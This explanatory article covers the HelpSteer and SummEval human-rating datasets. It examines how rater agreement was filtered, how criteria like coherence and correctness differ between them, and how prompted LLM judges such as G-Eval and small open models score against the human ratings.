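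Complexity has two definitions. The main text of the HelpSteer paper defines it as intellectual depth, or whether writing the response would take specialist knowledge, while the guidelines mainly describe vocabulary and sentence structure. The two usually go together, but a plain-language explanation of a difficult subject could score high on the first definition and low on the second. Even with the guidelines, the distinctions between scores can be fine. Two good summaries of the blue-light passage are similar in length and difficulty, but one gets 3 for complexity and the other 2, possibly because the first mentions liquid crystal displays.

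### HelpSteer2: more raters and more varied responses

By 2024, HelpSteer was no longer good enough for training strong reward models. In June of that year, Wang and colleagues released HelpSteer2, which contains 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. It has fewer responses than HelpSteer, but several people rated each one.

More than 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users shared their conversations. Wang and colleagues kept only the users' messages and removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code, because they did not expect the raters to understand them. They grouped the remaining prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from each, giving extra weight to the most complex prompts. About 29% of the samples are conversations with several turns. In these, a language model wrote the assistant's earlier replies, and the raters judged only the final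 reply.

Each prompt has two responses from different sources. NVIDIA's own models, ranging from 8 to 340 billion parameters, wrote about 86% of the responses. Mistral's openly available Mixtral 8x7B wrote 8%, and people working for Scale AI wrote 6%. To vary the style, Wang and colleagues had SteerLM models write some responses with randomly chosen attribute settings, so some are long or short by design. HelpSteer2 is a much more varied test for a judge than HelpSteer, although all the models that wrote its responses are now far behind the best.

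About 1,000 people in the United States rated the responses, with at least three people rating each one. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response. Each response had 3.41 raters on average, which suggests that about a fifth needed the two extra raters.

Raters also scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other. Wang and colleagues found that this produced better calibrated scores, because a rater who thinks one response is much better can make the scores reflect that. But like the scores for SummEval's groups of summaries, these scores are not fully independent. A mediocre response may get a lower score next to an excellent one than next to a poor one.

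The order of the responses may also have affected their scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024), a follow-up that added direct comparisons between the paired responses, reports that the second response scored higher on helpfulness in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. Raters may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The researchers could not tell which, and the gap is small.

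### Rater agreement at three stages

Wang and colleagues published quadratically weighted kappas for HelpSteer2 at three stages of the work.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

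At first, the raters agreed only moderately on helpfulness and hardly at all on coherence. Wang and colleagues worked with Scale AI to settle questions that the guidelines had left open, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account and how to judge helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. Scale AI also had at least two people review each rating, and removed ratings from people whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others.

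The researchers then discarded outlying ratings. When a response had more than three ratings, they kept the three closest together. The slides on HelpSteer2 give the example of helpfulness scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The average of all five is 0.8, but the three closest scores are all 0, so the response gets a 0.

This makes sense if the odd score is a mistake, and there is some evidence that it usually is. In *HelpSteer3*, a later dataset that follows the same rule, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked through early ratings and concluded that outliers tended to be wrong. However, HelpSteer2's rule would also discard the score of the only person who noticed a serious error. SummEval's second round instead put such a rater under pressure to reconsider.

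In the last step, Wang and colleagues removed responses for which the three closest raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Scores of 1, 2 and 4, for example, span three points. They chose this limit because smaller differences can reflect taste as well as misunderstanding. If either response to a prompt failed this test, they dropped both. This step removed about 10% of the samples.

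They and Scale AI excluded about half of the ratings. Judging by the average of 3.41 raters per response, keeping three raters per response and dropping a tenth of the samples would remove only about a fifth of the ratings. Most of the exclusions must therefore have come from the other quality checks, such as removing unreliable raters.

#### How much of the improvement is real?

Filters like these raise kappa even if nobody rates any better. Suppose three people choose scores from 0 to 4 entirely at random, so that their kappa is 0. If a researcher then drops every response on which the scores span more than two points, which is 48% of them, the kappa for the rest is 0.50. HelpSteer2's raters were not guessing, and the final filter dropped far fewer responses, so its effect must have been much smaller. But the final kappas still partly reflect how strictly the researchers filtered.

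HelpSteer2-Preference shows how much filtering can raise agreement on real data. The same raters had also stated which of the two responses they preferred and how strongly. Keeping only the three closest ratings and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised the kappa of these preferences from 0.489 to 0.843.

The cause of the rise in kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706 is less clear. The slides credit better interpretation of the guidelines, but the paper also lists the selection of the three closest raters among the causes. The researchers seem to have selected those raters by their helpfulness scores, which are almost unrelated to verbosity, so the selection could hardly have raised the kappa for verbosity from 0.342 to 0.536. Clearer guidelines and the removal of unreliable raters probably caused most of that increase, and they very likely raised agreement on helpfulness as well.

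The last step added 0.085 to the kappa for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, but only 0.041 for coherence and about 0.01 each for complexity and verbosity. Attributes more closely related to helpfulness gained more, as one would expect from a filter based only on helpfulness. Almost all of the raters' disagreements about complexity and verbosity remain in the data.

#### Why coherence has such a low kappa

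A kappa of 0.428 for coherence is possible even when raters give similar scores. If nearly every score is a 3 or a 4, the disagreement expected by chance is small, so even minor differences between raters lower kappa a lot. The published spread of the scores allows a rough estimate of the typical gap between two raters, if each published score is treated as the average of three ratings. The average squared gap is between 0.6 and 0.9 for all five attributes, so the raters were about as close in points on coherence as on helpfulness. Kappa is lower for coherence because the scores vary little from one response to another, which also limits how well a judge can match them.

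### How the scores differ between the datasets

The published score for each HelpSteer2 response is the average of the three retained ratings, rounded to a whole number. In HelpSteer, the score is one person's rating. The table compares the two datasets, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Attribute | Mean, HelpSteer | Mean, HelpSteer2 | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
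|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 (0.98) | 2.87 (1.27) | | |
| Correctness | 2.84 (0.99) | 2.96 (1.27) | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.30 (0.77) | 3.64 (0.65) | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 1.44 (0.82) | 1.70 (0.70) | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 (0.93) | 2.00 (0.76) | 0.26 | 0.06 |

All five averages are higher in HelpSteer2, which Wang and colleagues attribute to stronger models. Helpfulness and correctness scores are also considerably more spread out. Averaging over three raters normally narrows the spread, so the responses themselves probably varied more in quality, which is plausible because the largest model in HelpSteer2 has more than 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. Rating the responses in pairs may also have encouraged raters to use more of the scale.

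Coherence scores in HelpSteer2 average 3.64 out of 4, so most responses are close to perfect and there are few bad ones for a judge to detect. Wang and colleagues think this is also why coherence became a weaker predictor of helpfulness. A random sample of the dataset may contain hardly any responses with the lowest scores. To avoid this problem, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, selected 500 prompts so that every score on every attribute appeared at least 20 times. They used these prompts to test whether models could choose responses to fit a given set of preferences. This selection better tests whether a model can recognise an incoherent response, but the results no longer show how the model would do on a typical mix of responses.

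#### Is correctness a separate test?

Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, so their scores are nearly interchangeable. The published statistics imply that the average squared difference between a response's two scores is 0.19. Because the scores are whole numbers, any two that differ have a squared difference of at least 1, so at least 81% of responses have the same score for both attributes.

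If three new people rated the same responses for helpfulness, their scores would probably correlate with the existing helpfulness scores at about 0.92, according to a standard formula for averaged ratings. That is slightly lower than the 0.94 correlation between the two attributes. The two attributes correlate so closely partly because the same people scored both, often with the same overall impression in mind. The definitions also overlap, since a response that fails to do what the user asked loses points on both scales.

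Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for the correlation's rise from 0.85 to 0.94, which is that factual accuracy matters more to helpfulness once nearly all responses are coherent. That may be true, but the greater spread of scores and the use of three raters would also tend to raise the correlation.

A judge's results for helpfulness and correctness on HelpSteer2 should count as roughly one result. A judge whose scores correlate at 0.70 with human helpfulness scores would be expected to reach about 0.66 on correctness (0.70 × 0.94) even if it just rated helpfulness again. To find out whether a judge can distinguish the two, a researcher would have to look at responses whose human scores for helpfulness and correctness differ, such as the full-sentence answer about the song.

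Some evidence suggests that the distinction is still useful for training. When Wang and colleagues trained a SteerLM assistant without the helpfulness scores from HelpSteer, its result on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, rose from 0.561 to 0.575. When they left out the correctness scores instead, it fell to 0.547. But the two attributes were less closely related in HelpSteer, and the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

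Even in HelpSteer, the other attributes explain little of helpfulness once correctness is known. Wang and colleagues calculated that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together account for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone, which has a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness, accounts for 72.7%. All four contributions were statistically significant, but with 37,120 responses even a tiny effect would be. Coherence seems to be related to helpfulness mainly because coherent responses also tend to be correct.

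#### Verbosity and helpfulness

The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that verbosity had less influence on HelpSteer2's raters. If they are right, HelpSteer2 is better suited to its aim of stopping models from learning to prefer longer responses.

The change in the responses could also have produced this result. Many HelpSteer responses were terse, so extra detail often supplied something the user needed. HelpSteer2 responses have an average verbosity of 2.00, the score for a response that is neither long nor short for its prompt. Some are too short and others too long. If people dislike both, the correlation can be close to 0 even though verbosity matters a lot to them, because correlation only measures how well a straight line fits. The responses written with random verbosity settings would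 weaken the correlation further. Whatever the cause, knowing how good a response is helps a judge least with verbosity, so verbosity is a more independent test than correctness.

### What the later datasets collect

NVIDIA has since moved away from separate scores. HelpSteer2-Preference, released in October 2024, keeps the responses and attribute scores from HelpSteer2 and adds direct comparisons between paired responses. After scoring both responses, raters had said which was better on a scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie, and written a short justification.

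The stated preferences correlate at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness scores. But raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so a five-point scale evidently misses some differences that people notice when they compare responses directly. Wang and colleagues also found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness did slightly better on RewardBench than one trained on all five attributes (93.0% against 92.4%). They noted that a single score is also simpler to use, because users don't have to decide how to weight five scores that may conflict.

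HelpSteer3, from March 2025, replaced the scores with written feedback from more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries. Each comment is two to ten sentences long and begins with a rating of the response as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. There are no separate ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. Other people then edited many of the responses to address the comments. Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed set of attributes may not capture everything that matters about a response. For example, a low correctness score does not show where the error is, which is a serious drawback if the response is thousands of words long.

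*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a companion dataset released in the same month, has a single preference from −3 to 3, with a brief justification, for each of 40,476 pairs of responses, but no attribute ratings. The prompts cover science, programming and 13 languages besides English. The kappa is 0.890, again after removing outlying ratings and pairs with large disagreements. Researchers can use this dataset to test whether a judge chooses the same responses as people, but not whether it can rate coherence or verbosity. HelpSteer2 is still the most recent dataset in the series for testing such ratings.

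A set of scores for several attributes also contains information that a single preference does not. *Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to tell human ratings from those of LLM judges, using groups of four ratings. Given only the five HelpSteer2 scores, RoBERTa, a small language model, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 98.1 out of 100. With the single preferences from HelpSteer3, it reached only 50.9. LLM judges apparently combine the five scores differently from people, even if a judge's scores correlate fairly well with human scores on each attribute. HelpSteer2's filtering may explain some of the difference, since its human scores are rounded averages of raters selected for their agreement and would not look quite like one person's ratings.

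## The same words, different criteria

SummEval and the HelpSteer datasets both have a criterion called coherence, and SummEval's consistency sounds much like HelpSteer's correctness. But the raters worked from different definitions, so a text that deserves a high score under one can deserve a lower score under the other. A judge's result on one criterion therefore may not hold for its counterpart.

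The problem is common in research on generated text. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a review in which Howcroft and colleagues found 204 dimensions of quality across 165 papers and reduced them to 71 distinct criteria. More than half of the 478 evaluation questions in that review had no definition of the criterion. SummEval and HelpSteer are unusually well documented.

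Chehbouni and colleagues borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a background concept, which covers everything a word might mean, and a systematized concept, which is the precise meaning researchers adopt for a study. The datasets share a background concept of coherence, but their systematized concepts differ.

The table compares all nine criteria. A scale is evaluative if a higher score is better, and descriptive if a higher score only means more of something. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a form on which researchers record how they ran a human evaluation, including whether a scale was evaluative or descriptive and whether raters judged a text relative to the input.

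| Criterion | Rewards | Penalises | Type | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval coherence | Sentences that build into an organised whole | A heap of related facts | Evaluative | The summary alone |
| SummEval consistency | Statements that follow from the article | Invented or altered facts | Evaluative | The article |
| SummEval fluency | Well-written individual sentences | Bad grammar and formatting | Evaluative | The summary alone |
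| SummEval relevance | The article's important points | Redundancy and excess; on the rating form, also omissions | Evaluative | The article |
| HelpSteer helpfulness | Doing what the user wanted | Missing the point of the request | Evaluative | The prompt |
| HelpSteer correctness | Accurate, complete answers | Errors, inventions and omissions | Evaluative | The prompt and the facts |
| HelpSteer coherence | Clear, logical writing in a steady style | Contradictions, confusing passages and, in the short definition, repetition | Evaluative | The response, perhaps with earlier turns |
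| HelpSteer complexity | Nothing; higher means more advanced language | Nothing | Descriptive | The response alone |
| HelpSteer verbosity | Nothing; higher means longer or more detailed | Nothing | Descriptive | The prompt |

### Coherence

In the SummEval paper, a coherent summary must "build from sentence to sentence". HelpSteer's short definition of coherence requires a response to be easy to follow, keep to one style, and avoid contradicting or repeating itself. A text can meet HelpSteer's definition even if its sentences don't build on one another.

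One example in the HelpSteer2 guidelines is a response to a request for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. The response has 20 items, eight of which begin "Try over-the-counter", and as printed it breaks off in the middle of a word. It still gets 4 for coherence, the highest score. That is reasonable because the user asked for a list. But most of the items could appear in any order, so a judge that applied SummEval's definition of coherence would probably mark the response down as a heap of related facts.

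HelpSteer's coherence also covers faults that SummEval assigns to other criteria. HelpSteer has no fluency scale, so run-on sentences and confusing wording lower the coherence score. The SummEval experts gave the garbled summary of the Buckingham Palace story 1.7 for fluency and 3.3 for coherence. A HelpSteer rater would have had to combine the two in one score.

Contradictions also count against different criteria in SummEval and HelpSteer. If a summary gives two different dates for the same event, at least one does not follow from the article (unless the article contradicts itself too), so the summary loses marks for consistency in SummEval. In HelpSteer, the contradiction lowers coherence, and the wrong date also lowers correctness.

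The names of the criteria are easy to mix up. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* used GPT-4o mini to replace a few words in the HelpSteer2 judge prompt with synonyms, and the model changed "consistent" to "coherent". The swap does little harm in HelpSteer2, where self-consistency is part of coherence, but in SummEval the two words name separate criteria.

### Consistency and correctness

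SummEval's consistency rating depends only on whether the summary's statements follow from the article. HelpSteer's correctness rating also depends on whether the response is complete and does what the prompt asks.

The blue-light example in the HelpSteer guidelines shows the difference because it asks for a summary, so SummEval's definitions apply to it directly. The response that copied one sentence from the passage got only 1 for correctness. It should get 5 out of 5 for SummEval's consistency, since a copied sentence always follows from its source. SummEval's raters would penalise the missing content under relevance if they followed the form's definition.

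The two criteria can also differ over true statements that are not in the source. One CNN/DailyMail reference summary dates an encounter between a US plane and Russia to "april 7". Fabbri and colleagues list dates that do not appear in the article among the faults of the references, and the experts gave this summary 1.7 for consistency. The date may well be right, since the summary came from a news organisation. A rater checking facts in general, as HelpSteer's guidelines require, would have no reason to penalise a correct date, although they might object that it was not in the supplied text.

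A judge that checks every statement against the source could therefore do very well on consistency in SummEval but overrate incomplete answers in HelpSteer. A judge that checks facts against its own knowledge may accept true additions that SummEval's experts marked as invented.

### Where repetition counts

The SummEval paper lists redundancy under relevance, while HelpSteer's short definition lists repetition under coherence. Repetition can also raise HelpSteer's verbosity score. SummEval has no verbosity scale, and its closest equivalent is the relevance penalty for excess information.

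SummEval's experts did not always apply the criteria as the paper defines them. They marked the garbled summary down most for fluency, and gave it 4.3 for relevance despite its repetition.

The averages for whole systems show a different pattern. Fabbri and colleagues measured how much of each system's output was repeated words and phrases, and calculated Kendall correlations between these measurements and the experts' scores.

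| Repetition of | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | −0.38 | 0.10 | −0.07 | −0.37 |
| Two-word phrases | −0.38 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.46 |
| Three-word phrases | −0.22 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.26 |

For two-word phrases, the more repetitive system had the lower relevance score in 99 of the 136 pairs, and the lower coherence score in 94. The exact sizes of the correlations are uncertain with so few systems, but in all three rows repetition is more strongly linked to coherence and relevance than to fluency.

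Two kinds of repetition probably explain this. Repeating a word within a sentence makes it ungrammatical, which is a fluency problem, but repeating information across sentences can leave each one grammatical. NEUSUM, which copies sentences from the article, repeats about 5.3% of its short phrases but scores 4.90 for fluency. Improve-abs, which writes its own sentences, repeats about 5.4% and scores only 3.65. (The paper prints identical figures for two-word and three-word phrases for nearly all systems, so one set is probably wrong.) NEUSUM scores only 3.22 for coherence, but repetition is probably not the only reason, since the system also joins sentences from different parts of the article.

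Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) drew up standard definitions in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* after reading about 300 papers. Their detailed definition of fluency requires sentences to be "non-repetitive". To test whether judges notice repetition, they added duplicate wording to good texts, for example describing a tablet as "cheaper at a lower price". A judge prompt based on their definition would move some of SummEval's redundancy penalty from relevance to fluency.

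### Short definitions and full guidelines

Hu and colleagues distinguish between definitions that are clear but different and definitions too vague for raters to be sure what they mean. Both problems occur within the datasets, as in the two versions of SummEval's fluency and relevance definitions discussed above.

HelpSteer's short definition of coherence includes a rule against repetition, but its score descriptions do not. A response that makes the same clear point twice can therefore fit the description of a 4. A judge given only the short definition may deduct a point for the repetition, while a judge given the full scale may not.

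HelpSteer2 did not resolve this. In its guidelines, Wang and colleagues added a parenthesis to the rule, mentioning stories, dialogues and open-ended questions. They may have meant that the rule applies mainly to such tasks, or they may have meant these only as examples. Raters could also tick boxes for repetitions, changes of style and contradictions, but the guidelines do not specify how many points to deduct for a tick. The score descriptions name only one of these three faults, contradictions.

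Besides having two definitions (intellectual depth in the paper, language in the guidelines), complexity has a scale whose criteria change partway through. Scores of 0 to 2 depend on who could understand the response, but a 3 or a 4 also depends on who could have written it. An expert's explanation that a child would understand therefore fits both ends of the scale. HelpSteer2 renamed the attribute "Simple/Complex Language", which is closer to the guidelines' definition, but kept the same score descriptions.

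For their experiments with finished assistants, Wang and colleagues used automatic measures that gave these words another set of meanings. They measured complexity by reading grade, which depends on word and sentence length, and verbosity by the number of characters, regardless of the prompt. They treated low perplexity, which means that a language model finds a text easy to predict, as a sign of coherence. But a repeated sentence is very easy to predict, so this measure may reward repetition.

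Their training experiments roughly show how well these measures match the human scores. If a measure captures an attribute, leaving that attribute out of training should change the measure more than leaving out any other. This was true for complexity and verbosity. Without the complexity scores, the average reading grade fell from 8.66 to 8.02, the largest drop for any single attribute. But leaving out the coherence scores raised perplexity only from 2.88 to 2.97, while leaving out the verbosity scores raised it to 3.72. These small experiments suggest that perplexity is a poor substitute for HelpSteer's coherence scores, and that the complexity scores are at least somewhat related to language.

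### One summary under both sets of criteria

A constructed example shows how the same faults affect different scores. Suppose the prompt asks for a brief summary of this article:

> The council voted on Monday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. Engineers found cracks in two of its supports in March. The bridge will close on 1 June, and the work should take four months.

The summary has one wrong fact (six months instead of four) and one repeated sentence:

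The Mill Street bridge will close on 1 June. Engineers found cracks in two of its supports. Repairs should take six months.

The table gives plausible scores for this summary and for a version without the two faults. The scores reflect one reading of the definitions, and real raters might differ by a point.

| Criterion | Clean | With faults | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval coherence (1–5) | 5 | 4 | The last sentence goes back instead of building on the one before |
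| SummEval consistency (1–5) | 5 | 3 | "Six months" contradicts the article |
| SummEval fluency (1–5) | 5 | 5 | None; every sentence is grammatical |
| SummEval relevance (1–5) | 5 | 4 | The repeated sentence is redundant |
| HelpSteer helpfulness (0–4) | 4 | 2 or 3 | Mainly the wrong fact |
| HelpSteer correctness (0–4) | 4 | 2 | A response with false information cannot get a 3 |
| HelpSteer coherence (0–4) | 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 under the short definition, 4 under the score descriptions |
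| HelpSteer complexity (0–4) | 1 | 1 | None |
| HelpSteer verbosity (0–4) | 2 | 3 | The repetition makes the summary longer than it needs to be |

The wrong fact lowers both SummEval's consistency score and HelpSteer's correctness score. If the summary left out the duration, consistency would return to 5, because everything in the summary would follow from the article, but correctness would probably rise only to 3, because a detail would be missing.

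The repeated sentence is harder for a judge to handle. It lowers two SummEval scores, raises HelpSteer's verbosity score, and may lower HelpSteer's coherence score. A judge that ignored repetition would rate the summary's coherence a point too high for SummEval, but it could match HelpSteer raters who relied on the score descriptions. A judge that always deducted a point for repetition would match SummEval but could be too strict for HelpSteer.

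### Judges on both versions of coherence

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tested the same seven judges on both datasets. The researchers made small changes to each prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and estimated each judge's marginal reliability. This is the share of variation in the texts' estimated quality that reflects real differences between them, as the judge sees them, rather than uncertainty in the estimates. It measures how stable a judge is, not whether people would agree with it.

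For coherence, the seven judges' reliability ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 on SummEval, above the conventional minimum of 0.70, but only from 0.40 to 0.68 on HelpSteer2. GPT-4o (May 2024) fell from 0.94 to 0.67, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) from 0.84 to 0.40. The order of the judges also changed. GPT-4o mini was joint second on SummEval but fifth on HelpSteer2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from fourth to first.

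The different definitions may not be the main cause. Most HelpSteer2 responses are highly coherent, which alone would lower reliability. SummEval's consistency scores also bunch near the top, and four of the seven judges fell below 0.70 on that criterion. The datasets also contain different kinds of text. Whatever the cause, rating coherence well on one dataset does not establish that a judge can do so on the other. A researcher who wants to claim that a judge can rate coherence on both datasets must test it on each, using that dataset's definition in the prompt.

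## Scoring LLM judges on SummEval

Researchers began testing prompted language models on SummEval's 1,600 summaries in 2023. G-Eval was one of the first methods, and later studies reuse its prompts, criticise them or compare their own judges' results with G-Eval's.

### G-Eval

In *G-EVAL* (2023), Liu, Iter and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 (March 2023) a prompt that described the task and defined one criterion. For coherence, they used the long definition from the SummEval paper's main text, not the short one on the raters' form. They ended the prompt with "Evaluation Steps:" and let the model write its own instructions. They then added an article and one of its summaries, and the model filled in a score.

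The steps that the model wrote for scoring coherence mix it with relevance. One step is to check whether the summary covers the article's main topic and key points, which SummEval's raters scored as part of relevance.

Liu and colleagues also noticed that models return whole numbers, even when the prompt asks for decimals, and may give the same number to most texts. Many summaries then tie. To separate them, G-Eval weights each possible score by its probability:

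score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

In this formula, p(3) is the probability that the model answers 3. These probabilities were not available from GPT-4, so Liu and colleagues ran each prompt 20 times with random variation and counted the answers to estimate them. If a summary got twelve 3s, seven 4s and one 2, its score would be 3.3.

The table gives summary-level Spearman correlations with the human scores, calculated within each article. UniEval is a smaller language model trained specifically to evaluate text. The GPT-3.5 model dates from November 2022.

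| Evaluator | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| UniEval | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, no generated steps | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4, no description | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

GPT-4 clearly beat ROUGE and GPT-3.5 on every criterion. It led UniEval by a wide margin on relevance but had almost no lead on coherence. The generated steps improved performance by only about 0.01 to 0.02. Removing the description, which presumably means the definition of the criterion, lowered performance by 0.06 to 0.09.

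Probability weighting raised the Spearman correlation for coherence from 0.560 to 0.582 but lowered the Kendall correlation from 0.472 to 0.457. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher Kendall correlation without weighting to tied scores. Ties shrink the denominator of the Kendall formula, so a judge that gives equal scores to summaries it cannot separate gets a higher correlation than one that guesses which is better.

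The G-Eval paper reports an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 as its main result, but the four GPT-4 figures in its table average 0.536. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, used G-Eval's code to recalculate the correlations from GPT-4's released answers and could not reproduce the published numbers. Their Kendall values are still within 0.03 of the published ones, so the paper's overall findings hold, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between versions of G-Eval mean little.

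### Small judges in 2026

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, June 2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These models are far weaker than the best models of 2026, but each can run on a single graphics processor. The table shows the eight that did best on SummEval. Each cell gives the Spearman correlation with the experts' scores, then Cohen's kappa with all scores split into two classes, 4 or higher and below 4.

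| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.62 / 0.47 | 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.42 / 0.22 | 0.48 / 0.38 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.38 / 0.05 | 0.49 / 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.60 / 0.43 | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.37 / 0.11 | 0.46 / 0.38 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.49 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.07 | 0.49 / 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 / 0.33 | 0.48 / 0.41 | 0.36 / 0.13 | 0.44 / 0.35 |
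| Qwen3-4B | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.34 / 0.29 | 0.42 / 0.23 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.41 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.24 | 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.38 / 0.06 |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | 0.36 / 0.14 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.24 / 0.19 | 0.30 / 0.12 |

Phi-4, a Microsoft model from December 2024, did best overall, with Spearman correlations of 0.62 on coherence and 0.42 on fluency. Seven of the eight judges had their lowest correlation on fluency. Laddha and colleagues conclude that small models judge logical structure better than grammar and readability. But SummEval's fluency scores bunch near 5, which would also lower the fluency correlations.

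The kappa figures also suggest that some judges were too strict. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus ranked summaries for fluency about as well as most of the others, but its kappa was only 0.05. A judge that gave many 3s to summaries the experts considered nearly perfect would get this result.

The paper describes consistency as the easiest criterion for most judges. All eight do have their highest kappa on consistency, but six have a higher Spearman correlation on coherence than on consistency.

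The choice of measure also affects which judge looks best. Averaged over the four criteria, Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) had the smallest mean squared error of all 16 models, 0.95, but a Spearman correlation of only 0.29. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus had the third-largest error, 2.37, and the second-highest correlation, 0.49. When most human scores are high, a judge that gives nearly every summary a high score will make small errors even if it cannot rank the summaries.

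Phi-4's 0.62 on coherence is not comparable with GPT-4's 0.58 in G-Eval, because Laddha and colleagues pooled all the summaries, whereas Liu and colleagues calculated correlations within each article. This choice can change the result substantially. In Chiang and Lee's results on Topical-Chat, a dataset of rated chatbot replies, ChatGPT's scores for whether a reply used the supplied facts had a Pearson correlation with human scores of 0.31 across all replies pooled together and 0.69 within each conversation.

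Laddha and colleagues also argue that reliable evaluation does not require large proprietary models. They tested no such models, so their SummEval results cannot settle the question. In the item response study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, did much better than Phi-4 on consistency but hardly any better on relevance, though the two studies used different prompts.

### One model, several prompts

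Chiang and Lee gave ChatGPT (June 2023) the same SummEval summaries each time but changed what it had to write. These are the Pearson correlations with human scores, calculated over all summaries together.

| What ChatGPT had to write | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A score only, with generated steps as in G-Eval | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| A score only, without those steps | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
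| An answer in any form | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| A score, then an explanation | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| An analysis, then a score | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

With the same model, the correlation on coherence ranged from 0.34 to 0.64, a wider gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in G-Eval. The generated steps helped on three criteria and hurt on fluency, and all four differences were statistically significant. Chiang and Lee point out that such steps often just paraphrase the criterion's definition.

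ChatGPT did better both when it wrote an analysis before the score and when it explained the score afterward, even though the later explanation could no longer affect the result. Chiang and Lee suggest that when a model is told to explain its score, it picks one that is easier to justify. Letting ChatGPT answer freely usually helped too, although it mostly still replied with only a number.

The results also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how much the answers vary at random. With G-Eval's method, ChatGPT's correlation on coherence fell from 0.45 to 0.36 when Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3. Averaging several answers produces finer scores only if the answers differ. When ChatGPT wrote an analysis before giving its score, the correlation fell less, from 0.64 to 0.59.

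Hu and colleagues (2024) also found that GPT-3.5 did best on SummEval when it analysed each summary before scoring it. Its average Pearson correlation was then 0.52, against 0.40 when it gave only a score. Adding rated summaries to the prompt as examples lowered the average to 0.37 with one example and 0.49 with five. More reasoning does not help every model. Phi-4-Reasoning, which Microsoft trained to reason at length, did slightly worse than plain Phi-4 on three of the four criteria.

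In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations*, Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1 (December 2023) a false rating of the summary from the opposite end of the scale and said it came from a human expert. Only 5% of its coherence scores and 31% of its consistency scores stayed the same. It is therefore safer to leave anyone else's rating of the text out of a judge prompt.

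#### The fluency prompt

Chiang and Lee found a more specific problem with G-Eval's result for fluency. The released prompt had a scale of 1 to 3, while SummEval's raters used 1 to 5. The prompt also listed spelling, punctuation and word choice, while the raters' form mentioned only well-written, grammatical sentences. When ChatGPT analysed each summary before scoring it, this mismatch significantly lowered its correlation with the human scores. Chiang and Lee think the analysis made ChatGPT keep more closely to the prompt's criteria, which differed from the ones the raters had used.

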